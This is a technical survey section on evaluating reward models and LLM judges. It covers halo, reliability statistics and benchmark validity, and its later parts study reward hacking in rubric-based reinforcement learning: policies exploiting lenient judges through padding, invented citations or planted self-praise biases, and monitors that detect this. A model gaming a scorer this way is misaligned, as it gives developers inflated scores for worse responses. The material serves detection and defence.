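Editing a response shows how a score reacts to a particular change. *RATE* (2024) explains why comparing existing responses is not enough. Helpful responses may also be longer or more polite, so a higher reward could come from any of these qualities. The aim is to estimate

average effect = average of [r(x, y with the quality) − r(x, y without it)]

where r is the reward and the two versions of response y are otherwise identical.

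The simplest tests change one decisive detail. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a test that replaces only the final answer in a mathematical solution. The reward should fall when a wrong answer replaces a right one and rise in the reverse case.

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues measured two properties of judges. Invariance is how often a judge's verdict stays the same after an edit that preserves the quality being judged. Sensitivity is how often the verdict changes after an edit that changes that quality. Both are necessary because a judge could get perfect invariance by never changing its verdict, or perfect sensitivity by changing it after every edit.

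The researchers tested one quality, whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits made a claim broader, for example by extending a result from one river basin to all of them. Others made a claim stronger, for example by changing "may improve" to "improves". Three people labelled 478 edits without knowing which sentence was the original, and the researchers kept the edits that a majority confirmed had the intended effect. They excluded types of edit on which people agreed less than 75 percent of the time.

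Seven judges gave graded scores. For each judge, the researchers chose the cut-off between verdicts so that invariance was at least 0.90, which made the judges comparable. Average invariance was 0.945, but average sensitivity was only 0.319:

| Edit | How often the verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | 44.5% |
| Extension to a new domain | 44.5% |
| Condition removed | 37.9% |
| One observation presented as a general fact | 35.8% |
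| Wider population | 29.9% |
| Intensifier added | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | 21.0% |
| Only format, register or word order changed | 5.5% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive judge, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the least, at 0.093. All seven judges responded more to broader claims than to stronger ones. A developer whose "confidence" dimension is supposed to penalise missing hedges should therefore test whether removing hedges changes the score.

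These results cover one quality and mostly small, inexpensive judges. A verdict can also stay the same because the scale is too coarse to record a change. More importantly, the invariance figure doesn't cover length, the best-known bias, because the researchers had to exclude both kinds of edit that lengthened a claim. People could not agree that these edits left the meaning unchanged, and some of the early padding did change it, since a phrase like "as is well known" adds a claim.

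The same approach can test several dimensions at once, because an edit may change one quality and preserve another. If the medical assistant's advice about crushing chest pain changes from "call an ambulance now" to "see your doctor this week", the urgency score should fall and the consideration score should stay the same. Making the reply ruder should lower the consideration score without changing the urgency score. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* includes 18 such edits, checked by people, for common qualities of text.

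*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) acknowledges that a language model can only approximate a rewrite that changes one quality and nothing else. As a precaution, the same model can also rewrite each response without changing that quality. If this neutral rewrite changes the score as much as the targeted one does, the rewriting itself may be responsible.

### Do judges show more halo than people?

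Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 judges of student essays for halo, where a judge's general impression of an essay influences its scores on separate dimensions. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Good essays tend to score well on every dimension, so correlations between the raw scores exaggerate halo. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the dimension's difficulty. Residual halo is the average correlation between dimensions after subtracting the predicted scores from the actual ones. For example, if the model predicts 3 for both grammar and argument but a judge gives both a 4, the judge may have liked the essay in general.

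The planned comparison seemed to show more halo in judges, with an average of 0.264 compared with 0.148 for trained people. But the judges had rated Portuguese essays on five dimensions, while the people had rated English essays under different rubrics. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges rate the same English essays as the people:

| Essay set | Judges, range | Judges, median | Two human raters |
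|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater in either set. This check is better evidence than the planned comparison, but Sunkavalli added it after seeing the first result and considers the question unresolved. The figures also depend heavily on the statistical model. The same human raters had residual halo of 0.00 to 0.26 when the model included only human ratings, and 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the judges, so halo figures from different studies are not directly comparable.

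Scoring each dimension in a separate call roughly halved median halo across six inexpensive judges, from 0.31 to 0.16, but scoring five dimensions then takes five calls. The same general impression can still influence each score, which may explain why some halo remained.

Even a judge that separates the dimensions can give scores that are too high or too low overall. The 12 judges' average scores on the Portuguese essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000, although their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Updating Claude Sonnet from version 4.5 to 4.6 lowered its average score by 133 points. A minimum score on one dimension can therefore become much stricter when the judge changes. Rating the same 20 essays before and after each update would usually have detected four of the five version changes studied.

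Some differences in level between a scorer's ratings and human ratings may arise because the two use different standards, and so measure different things under the same name. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that 99.5 percent of one scorer's errors on an essay dataset were ratings below the human ones. The human raters may have been comparing the writers with others in the same group, while the scorer applied a written description of native-like English.

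### Reliability statistics that describe the wrong thing

Developers sometimes report the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, as a measure of a judge's reliability. It measures how consistently a set of yes-or-no criteria ranks responses. For K criteria with an average correlation of ρ, it is approximately

Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

This formula doesn't use the correct answers. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, constructed short science answers so that the correct verdict on every criterion was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged each answer on ten criteria, with usable results for 180 answers. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. The judge's score is therefore not evidence that it judged poorly, because a perfect judge would have scored almost the same on these answers.

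The KR-20 coefficient depends heavily on how much the responses vary. In simulations with the judge's actual error rate of 4.72 percent, changing the mix of responses moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge with twice the error rate of another could get almost the same KR-20 if the responses it scored varied more.

Halo can even raise KR-20, because a judge that repeats its errors across one response's criteria makes the criteria appear more consistent. The judge's KR-20 averaged 0.522, but it would have averaged 0.470 if the judge had made errors independently at the same rates. A high KR-20 across several dimensions is therefore no evidence that the dimensions are distinct.

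Zhu found similar problems with two statistics that developers might mistake for the accuracy of pass-or-fail decisions. When the pass mark was four to seven criteria, a perfect scorer got only 0.54 to 0.68 on the dependability index and 0.75 to 0.85 on Livingston–Lewis accuracy. The dependability index compares squared distances from the pass mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the criteria as a sample from a larger set, so it counts the choice of criteria as a source of error.

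A developer with some correct labels can calculate any such statistic from both the labels and the judge's verdicts. Comparing the two results shows how much of the value comes from the responses rather than from the judge. Error rates are more useful. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4 percent of the points that were absent from an answer and rejected 0.1 percent of those that were present, so it was too lenient. Five of the 130 criteria accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so those are the ones to rewrite first.

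## Testing whether a better-rated scorer yields better responses

A dimension can accurately measure the quality it is named for and still do little to improve a model's responses. The direct test is to pick responses or train a policy with the scorer, then judge the results. Developers usually start with a benchmark because it is much faster. For example, running an 8-billion-parameter reward model through RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes.

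### How the benchmarks work

A reward model benchmark tests whether a scorer gives its highest rating to the response known to be best. Usually only the order of the ratings matters, so the same benchmark can be used for scorers with different scales.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) paired each prompt with one better and one worse response, so guessing would score 50 percent. In the Chat category, the difference in quality was fairly obvious. Chat Hard included trick questions and responses that looked good but answered a slightly different prompt. Safety covered both dangerous requests and harmless ones that contained alarming words, and Reasoning paired correct code and mathematics with faulty versions. A fifth category, drawn from older preference data, counted half as much as each of the others.

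The best scores on RewardBench soon passed 90, which left little room to tell good scorers apart. Some of the benchmark's prompts had also appeared in training data. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the developers of the Skywork reward models removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with the benchmark.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test than the first RewardBench, and leading models scored about 20 points lower on it. About 70 percent of its prompts are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users. In most domains the scorer has to pick the one right response out of four, so guessing scores 25 percent. A scorer that ranks the right response above any single wrong one 90 percent of the time would rank it first among four only about three quarters of the time.

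The table shows the six domains and the results of two scorers.

| Domain | Prompts | What the best response does | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Hybrid scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | 84.6 | 79.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an exact constraint, such as not using the letter "u" | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the right answer | 77.6 | 88.1 |
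| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as it should | 96.7 | 92.2 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked, not a similar one | 98.4 | 82.7 |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any of several correct answers, such as a colour of the rainbow | 81.2 | 97.3 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 85.1 |

In the Ties domain, the scorer must rate every correct answer above every wrong one. It also earns credit if the score gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

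Skywork had the top score when Malik and colleagues published their results. The hybrid scorer comes from *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026). It averages a rubric score, a judge's overall rating and, where possible, programmatic checks. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that chooses which criteria and tools to apply to each prompt. This judge reached 85.0, and 86.0 when it also had material specific to the prompt.

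### Predicting best-of-N results

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models to see whether RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-N results. They generated 16 responses to each prompt with a small model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, using prompts from seven benchmarks that covered mathematics, code, factual questions and instruction following. They then used each reward model to pick one response per prompt and measured the quality of the picks. The average results had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores. Among RewardBench 2's domains, Factuality was the best single predictor, and Math was especially predictive of results in mathematics and coding.

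They deliberately chose a fairly weak model. Stronger models got so many of their 16 responses right that the scorer's choice mattered less. The benchmark may therefore be less useful to a developer whose policy already does well. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Chen and colleagues found that an ordinary judge choosing from ten responses picked a correct one 97.7 percent of the time. Their improved judge scored almost 4 points higher than the ordinary one on RewardBench 2, but it reached only 97.8 percent on GSM8K, where perfect picks would have reached 97.9 percent.

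### Predicting the results of reinforcement learning

The benchmark predicted the results of training much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO, then averaged its scores on nine tasks. Its average before training was 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with training prompts like the policy's | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
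| The same, but with poor benchmark scores | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with different training prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Among the nine reward models in the first row, a 19-point difference in benchmark score had almost no effect on the trained policy. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best at picking responses, but training with it raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points.

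Across all 17 runs, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about 0.72. That figure depends heavily on the worst reward model, which scored 6.1 on the benchmark and ruined the policy. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.21. RewardBench 2 can therefore identify a terrible reward model, but it is a weak guide to which of several decent ones will train a better policy.

Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. They recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a model from the developer's own lineage instead of downloading the finished reward model. Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both start from the same base model, so the later stages of training seem to matter. The evidence comes from only three Llama-based reward models and one policy, although the gap remained when the researchers weakened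 the penalty for drifting from the original model.

### Why accurate scorers can be poor trainers

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but most reinforcement learning methods also use the gaps between them. Suppose two scorers rate four responses to the same prompt, listed here from worst to best:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Pairs in the right order | Variance |
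|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer A | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 6 of 6 | 0.000125 |
| Scorer B | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 5 of 6 | 0.0875 |

Scorer A is perfectly accurate, while scorer B ranks two responses the wrong way round. But if a training method weights each response by how far its score is from the average, the policy learns much faster from B, because the best response gets a weight of 0.35 under B and only 0.015 under A.

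Multiplying all of A's scores by 20 would fix the problem in this example, so a fair comparison requires putting the scorers on the same overall scale first. Even then, a scorer can have low variance on the policy's responses if it uses most of its scale to separate kinds of response the policy rarely produces.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low variance slows training no matter how accurate the scorer is. The minimum time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer.

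They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with six reward models, treating ArmoRM's scores as the true quality of each response. Five of the reward models learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and other models' responses. The researchers made the sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. Three of the six show the contrast:

| Reward model | Variance on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
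|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation with accuracy is partly due to the artificial sixth reward model, and with only six reward models, none of these correlations is precise.

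High variance does not make up for low accuracy. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in its own reward, but not the largest gains in true quality. The best reward model also differed from one policy to another, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

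These results fit the pattern in the RewardBench 2 study. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate scorer is always the best choice for it. GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation, which would also enlarge scorer A's small gaps and any noise in them.

For a multi-dimensional score, the variance that matters is the variance of the combined score. A strict combining rule can give all responses the same combined score even if they differ on every dimension, as ProRubric's single all-or-nothing group often did.

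### A benchmark for personal preferences

General benchmarks treat the same response as better for every user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has 2,830 pairs in which the better response meets a particular user's needs and the worse one is designed to ignore them. Human raters gave both high marks for general quality, although the worse responses scored somewhat lower. The most accurate scorer tested, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 72 to 76 percent of the time, depending on the subject.

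The researchers used six reward models for best-of-16 sampling and for PPO training with a very small policy. A language model with access to each user's criteria graded the results. The table ranks the reward models by average accuracy on the benchmark and by the quality of the responses they led to:

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Benchmark rank | Best-of-16 rank | PPO rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
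| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two such rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a reward model's two ranks and n is the number of reward models. For best-of-16, the squared differences add up to 26, so ρ is 1 − 156/210 = 0.26. For PPO they add up to 22, and ρ is 0.37. Two earlier personalised benchmarks did worse, with 0.09 each for best-of-16 and 0.03 and 0.14 for PPO.

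The evidence is too weak to support Ma and colleagues' description of their benchmark as a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. With six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The result also depends heavily on one reward model. Leaving out InternLM2 1.8B, which came last on the benchmark but second in use, would raise the correlations to 0.70 and 0.90. The researchers note that each accuracy figure rests on about a thousand pairs per subject, but this doesn't make up for having so few reward models to rank.

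### What one accuracy figure hides

In the RewardBench 2 table, the hybrid scorer has the better average but is almost 16 points behind Skywork on Focus. The averages would mislead a developer whose users mostly need answers that stay on topic. But Skywork did poorly on IF-RewardBench, which tests whether a scorer can rank responses by how well they follow instructions. Chen and colleagues found that its ranking had a correlation of only 0.13 with the correct one.

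A scorer can also do better than guessing on average but worse than guessing on some pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists an older Skywork model that averaged 67.6 on RM-Bench, where guessing would score 50. It scored 88.9 on the easy pairs but 42.1 on the hard ones, in which the worse response has the more impressive style.

The combining rule can hide a dimension that doesn't work at all. Suppose the medical assistant's combined score is 0.6 × accuracy + 0.3 × usefulness + 0.1 × confidence, with each dimension rated from 0 to 4. The largest possible error in a confidence rating changes a response's total by only 0.4, less than a single point of accuracy does. If the confidence ratings were random, the combined score would still rank most pairs correctly. The fault would become obvious only when a user asked for more weight on confidence.

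Choosing the weights on the same benchmark used to report accuracy, as HelpSteer2 did with RewardBench, inflates the reported accuracy. On 500 pairs, chance typically shifts the measured accuracy of a scorer whose true accuracy is 85 percent by up to about 1.6 points. If a developer tries 20 equally good sets of weights and reports the best result, that result could be about 3 points too high. The real effect is usually smaller, because different weights give the same answer on most pairs.

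### A minimum protocol

These checks take much less work than a full training run, and each can reveal a problem that the others miss.

1. **Use fresh prompts.** The developer should collect prompts from the intended users, search the training data for overlaps, and set the weights before looking at the test results.
2. **Report accuracy for each dimension.** Each dimension needs its own pairs, with human labels for that dimension. With 200 pairs and an accuracy of 85 percent, the margin of error is about 5 points either way.
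3. **Compare with a single-score baseline.** This should be a Bradley–Terry model built on the same language model and trained on the same responses. The comparison should include unfamiliar kinds of prompt, where joint training on ratings and comparisons had its largest advantage.
4. **Run a best-of-N trial with the actual policy.** The new scorer and the baseline should each pick from the same 16 responses. A random pick and the best available response show how much room there is for improvement.
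5. **Have people compare the picks.** Raters should see the two scorers' choices in random order, without knowing which is which. With 400 comparisons and no ties, a 55 percent win rate is only just distinguishable from an even split.

If the scorer is for reinforcement learning, the developer should also put its combined score and the baseline's on the same scale, then compare how much each varies across the policy's responses to each prompt. Short training runs with each scorer, starting from the same policy, are worth the extra compute. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, the reward model that did best in the best-of-16 test produced a worse policy than every other reward model except two with very poor benchmark scores.

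## Testing whether the score still holds after training against it

A scorer can do well in all of these tests and still become unreliable during training, because training changes the responses it has to rate. Suppose a judge gives full marks for accuracy to any response that cites a clinical guideline, even an invented one. If 1 percent of the original model's responses cite invented guidelines, a test on 500 responses will include about five of them, and the judge will look accurate. But those responses score well, so training makes them more common. If they reach 60 percent, the judge will be wrong about most of the responses it rates.

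Using a score only to choose among a few responses may do no harm. In a small test, *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) used a generated rubric to pick the best of five responses. The pick was dishonest in 5 of 18 tasks (28 percent), and in those five the model had produced no honest response. A random pick would have been dishonest 44 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning is riskier because it keeps searching for higher scores over hundreds of updates.

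### Tracking the proxy beside a reference

The first section's test for reward hacking checks the proxy score against a reference score. It comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which compared the reward models used in training with a "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement. At regular intervals during training, the policy answers a fixed set of held-out prompts, and both scorers rate the responses. Typically both scores rise at first, then diverge if the policy starts exploiting the proxy.

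In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this test every 20 steps while training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics. GPT-4o-mini provided the training rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, provided the reference score. On HealthBench's hard subset, the reference score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72 percent. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the reference score fell 22 points from its peak.

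A gap between the two judges' scores is weak evidence of hacking on its own, since one judge may be more lenient. But a fixed difference in leniency can't explain why one curve falls while the other rises.

### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined which criteria the training judge gets wrong. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. Their reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, they tested the policy on 300 prompts per domain and calculated

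exploitation rate = Σ wⱼnⱼuⱼ / Σ wⱼnⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, nⱼ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check, and uⱼ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Otherwise, nⱼ and uⱼ are 0. The rate is therefore the share of newly earned credit that the whole panel considers undeserved.

Suppose the training judge newly credits four criteria in a response about a swallowed battery:

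| Criterion | Weight | Panel members who reject it | Counts as undeserved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to go to an emergency department | 4 | 0 | No |
| Explains why batteries are dangerous | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Lists two warning signs | 2 | 2 | No |
| Says not to induce vomiting | 1 | 3 | Yes |

The rate is (3 + 1) / 10, or 40 percent. Counting criteria that most of the panel rejects would raise it to 60 percent, so requiring all three panel members to reject a criterion makes the measure conservative.

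Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They measured each judge's agreement with the panel's majority on the untrained model's responses.

| Training judge | Domain | Agreement before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
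| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in much the same way. The medical rate again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

**Random errors by the judge can produce a high exploitation rate.** Suppose a policy's responses fail 700 equally weighted criteria at two successive checks, and the judge wrongly credits a random 10 percent of them each time. About 63 will be newly credited by mistake. If the policy has also learned to meet 97 other criteria, the exploitation rate is 63/160, or 39 percent. If genuine gains later slow to 34 criteria, the rate rises to 65 percent without any new exploitation. However, random errors would not keep raising the judge's total score. In the weak-judge runs, that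 score rose almost to the end while the panel's levelled off, which is better evidence of hacking than the exploitation rate alone.

The medical models were also tested separately on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. With the weak training judge, the score rose from 21.4 percent before training to 29.3 percent at step 200, then fell to 27.7 percent by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper's text says a quarter). With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9 percent and was still 31.6 percent at step 450. Even with the weak judge, the later training undid only part of a real improvement.

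### How the training judges went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. Language models sorted them into three groups:

- **Partly met criteria (36.0 percent).** The criterion has several requirements, and the judge credits a response that meets only some of them. For example, a response might name a drug but leave out the required dose.
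- **Implied content (34.6 percent).** The judge credits something that the response never says, such as a warning that a doctor could infer from the rest of the advice.
- **Loose matching (29.4 percent).** The judge accepts a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the errors were split among the groups in nearly the same proportions. Both judges already had instructions to credit a criterion only if the response met every part of it, so repeating those instructions is unlikely to be enough. Splitting compound criteria and requiring the judge to quote its evidence would target the first two groups of errors more directly.

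Loose matching can also occur when the judge reads long records of an agent's work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on a real case. The criterion required a coding assistant not to reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to disclose a secret key but described the hidden rule against disclosing it. The judge passed the assistant because it had protected the key.

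### When the rubric is the problem

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse responses if the rubric leaves out something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the untrained model with the final medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when using the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when judging without them.

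The panel also rated five qualities and overall quality from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubrics. The table gives the ratings before and after training, on the study's own medical prompts and on HealthBench:

| Quality | Medical prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
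| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

The likely reason is that 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6 percent was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. On the medical prompts, responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. They earned 60.4 percent of the credit for safety disclaimers, up from 25.6 percent, but their safety rating fell slightly. ProRubric found that weighted sums favoured long, less appropriate medical responses, which fits this explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the rubrics.

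The result also depends partly on their instructions for the comparison, which said that a short, fully accurate response should beat a long list containing several errors. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it probably widened the gap between the two verdicts. People comparing the responses without that instruction might have favoured the untrained model less strongly.

Replacing the weak training judge with the strong one reduced the fall in overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 points in science. A developer who sees quality fall even with an accurate judge should add the missing criteria to the rubric instead of looking for a better judge.

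### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Calling three large models for every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which compares how the policy responds with and without the rubric in front of it:

1. They add the rubric to the policy's instructions and sample ten responses to each test prompt.
2. They calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each response when it sees the rubric.
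3. They calculate the same figure for the same response when the policy sees only the prompt.
4. They subtract the figure with the rubric from the figure without it, and average the results.

If a response averages −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.4. If training raises the average without the rubric to −0.7, the gap shrinks to −0.2. A gap closer to zero means the policy already tends to write the kind of response it would write if given the rubric.

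This works because policies do much better when given the rubric. The untrained medical model scored 0.75 on the panel's reference reward with the rubric and 0.25 without it, and training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38.

Across the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both rise and then flatten tend to correlate highly, so the timing of the peaks is more convincing. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run. In the medical runs with the weak judge, at all three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have lowered the reference reward by at most 0.13 percent, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 percent for stopping when the training judge's score peaked.

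The gap can't measure what the rubric leaves out. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving even though the panel preferred the untrained model when judging without the rubric. The gap is therefore useful for deciding when to run a more expensive check, but it can't replace one.

### CHERRL: planting a known bias

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when the policy starts exploiting them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this with CHERRL, a test environment that adds a known bias to the reward:

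training reward = clean judge's score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a blessing or reassuring tone, self-praise, and a fixed format. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with each bias on two tasks, following instructions and answering HealthBench questions.

They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the training reward had pulled away from the clean score and the feature was common among high-scoring responses. Because the exact thresholds are arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and took the most frequent result. Hacking occurred in six of the eight runs:

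| Task | Bias | Start of hacking | Odds ratio early in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Format | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature was already associated with good responses. Self-praise had an odds ratio of 0.53, meaning its odds were about half as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones. Policies tended to find a shortcut sooner when it was about as common in good responses as in bad ones, perhaps because ordinary learning didn't discourage it. A run that shows no sign of a shortcut after 300 steps can therefore still develop one later.

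The biases also damaged real performance. Training with the clean judge raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. This kind of damage may not show up on general benchmarks. With the self-praise bias, the model trained to follow instructions fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on a test of that skill but scored slightly above the untrained model on Arena-Hard.

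Wang and colleagues used the six runs to test an agent that looks for hacking in training logs. It is given the prompts, responses, rubrics and training scores, but not the clean scores. It compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut, and then narrows down when the shortcut became common. The best version found hacking in all six runs and dated its start to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that read individual responses and reasoning traces at fixed steps missed the hacking in three of the six runs, probably because an odd pattern in the responses is hard to recognise without comparing different stages of training.

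This comparison included only runs with hacking, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had one strong, planted bias, while a real judge may have many weaker ones. CHERRL is best used to test a monitoring system before anyone relies on it.

### Rubric Dropout

Yang and colleagues try to make hacking harder with Rubric Dropout. At every step, the method removes a random share of the rubric's criteria before calculating the reward, but always keeps at least three. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion adds nothing to the reward when that criterion has been removed.

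The table gives the average reference score late in training, between steps 400 and 600, along with the best score that ordinary training reached at any point:

| Model and domain | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout | Best score without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
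| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

Dropout generally reduced the late decline. But in every row, stopping ordinary training at its best point would have worked better than continuing with dropout. The best scores are slightly too high because each is the highest of about 30 noisy checks, but this can't explain differences of 10 points or more in science. Dropout is therefore useful alongside early stopping but doesn't replace it.

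Rates of 30 to 50 percent worked best. A rate of 60 percent lowered the late medical score to 27.7, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained at each step. POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which responses differ, scored 27.0, below ordinary training. The test used a simplified version of POW3R, but the result is a reason to monitor POW3R for hacking.

Many rubrics repeat the same requirement in different words. If two criteria are near-copies and each is independently removed 50 percent of the time, both are removed only 25 percent of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. Late reference scores were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher with Block Dropout than with ordinary dropout.

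Differences this small are uncertain, because almost every result comes from a single run. Only the 4B medical model had repeated runs, and two with the same 50 percent dropout scored 26.2 and 23.1. The 7-point gain for the 8B science model is more convincing.

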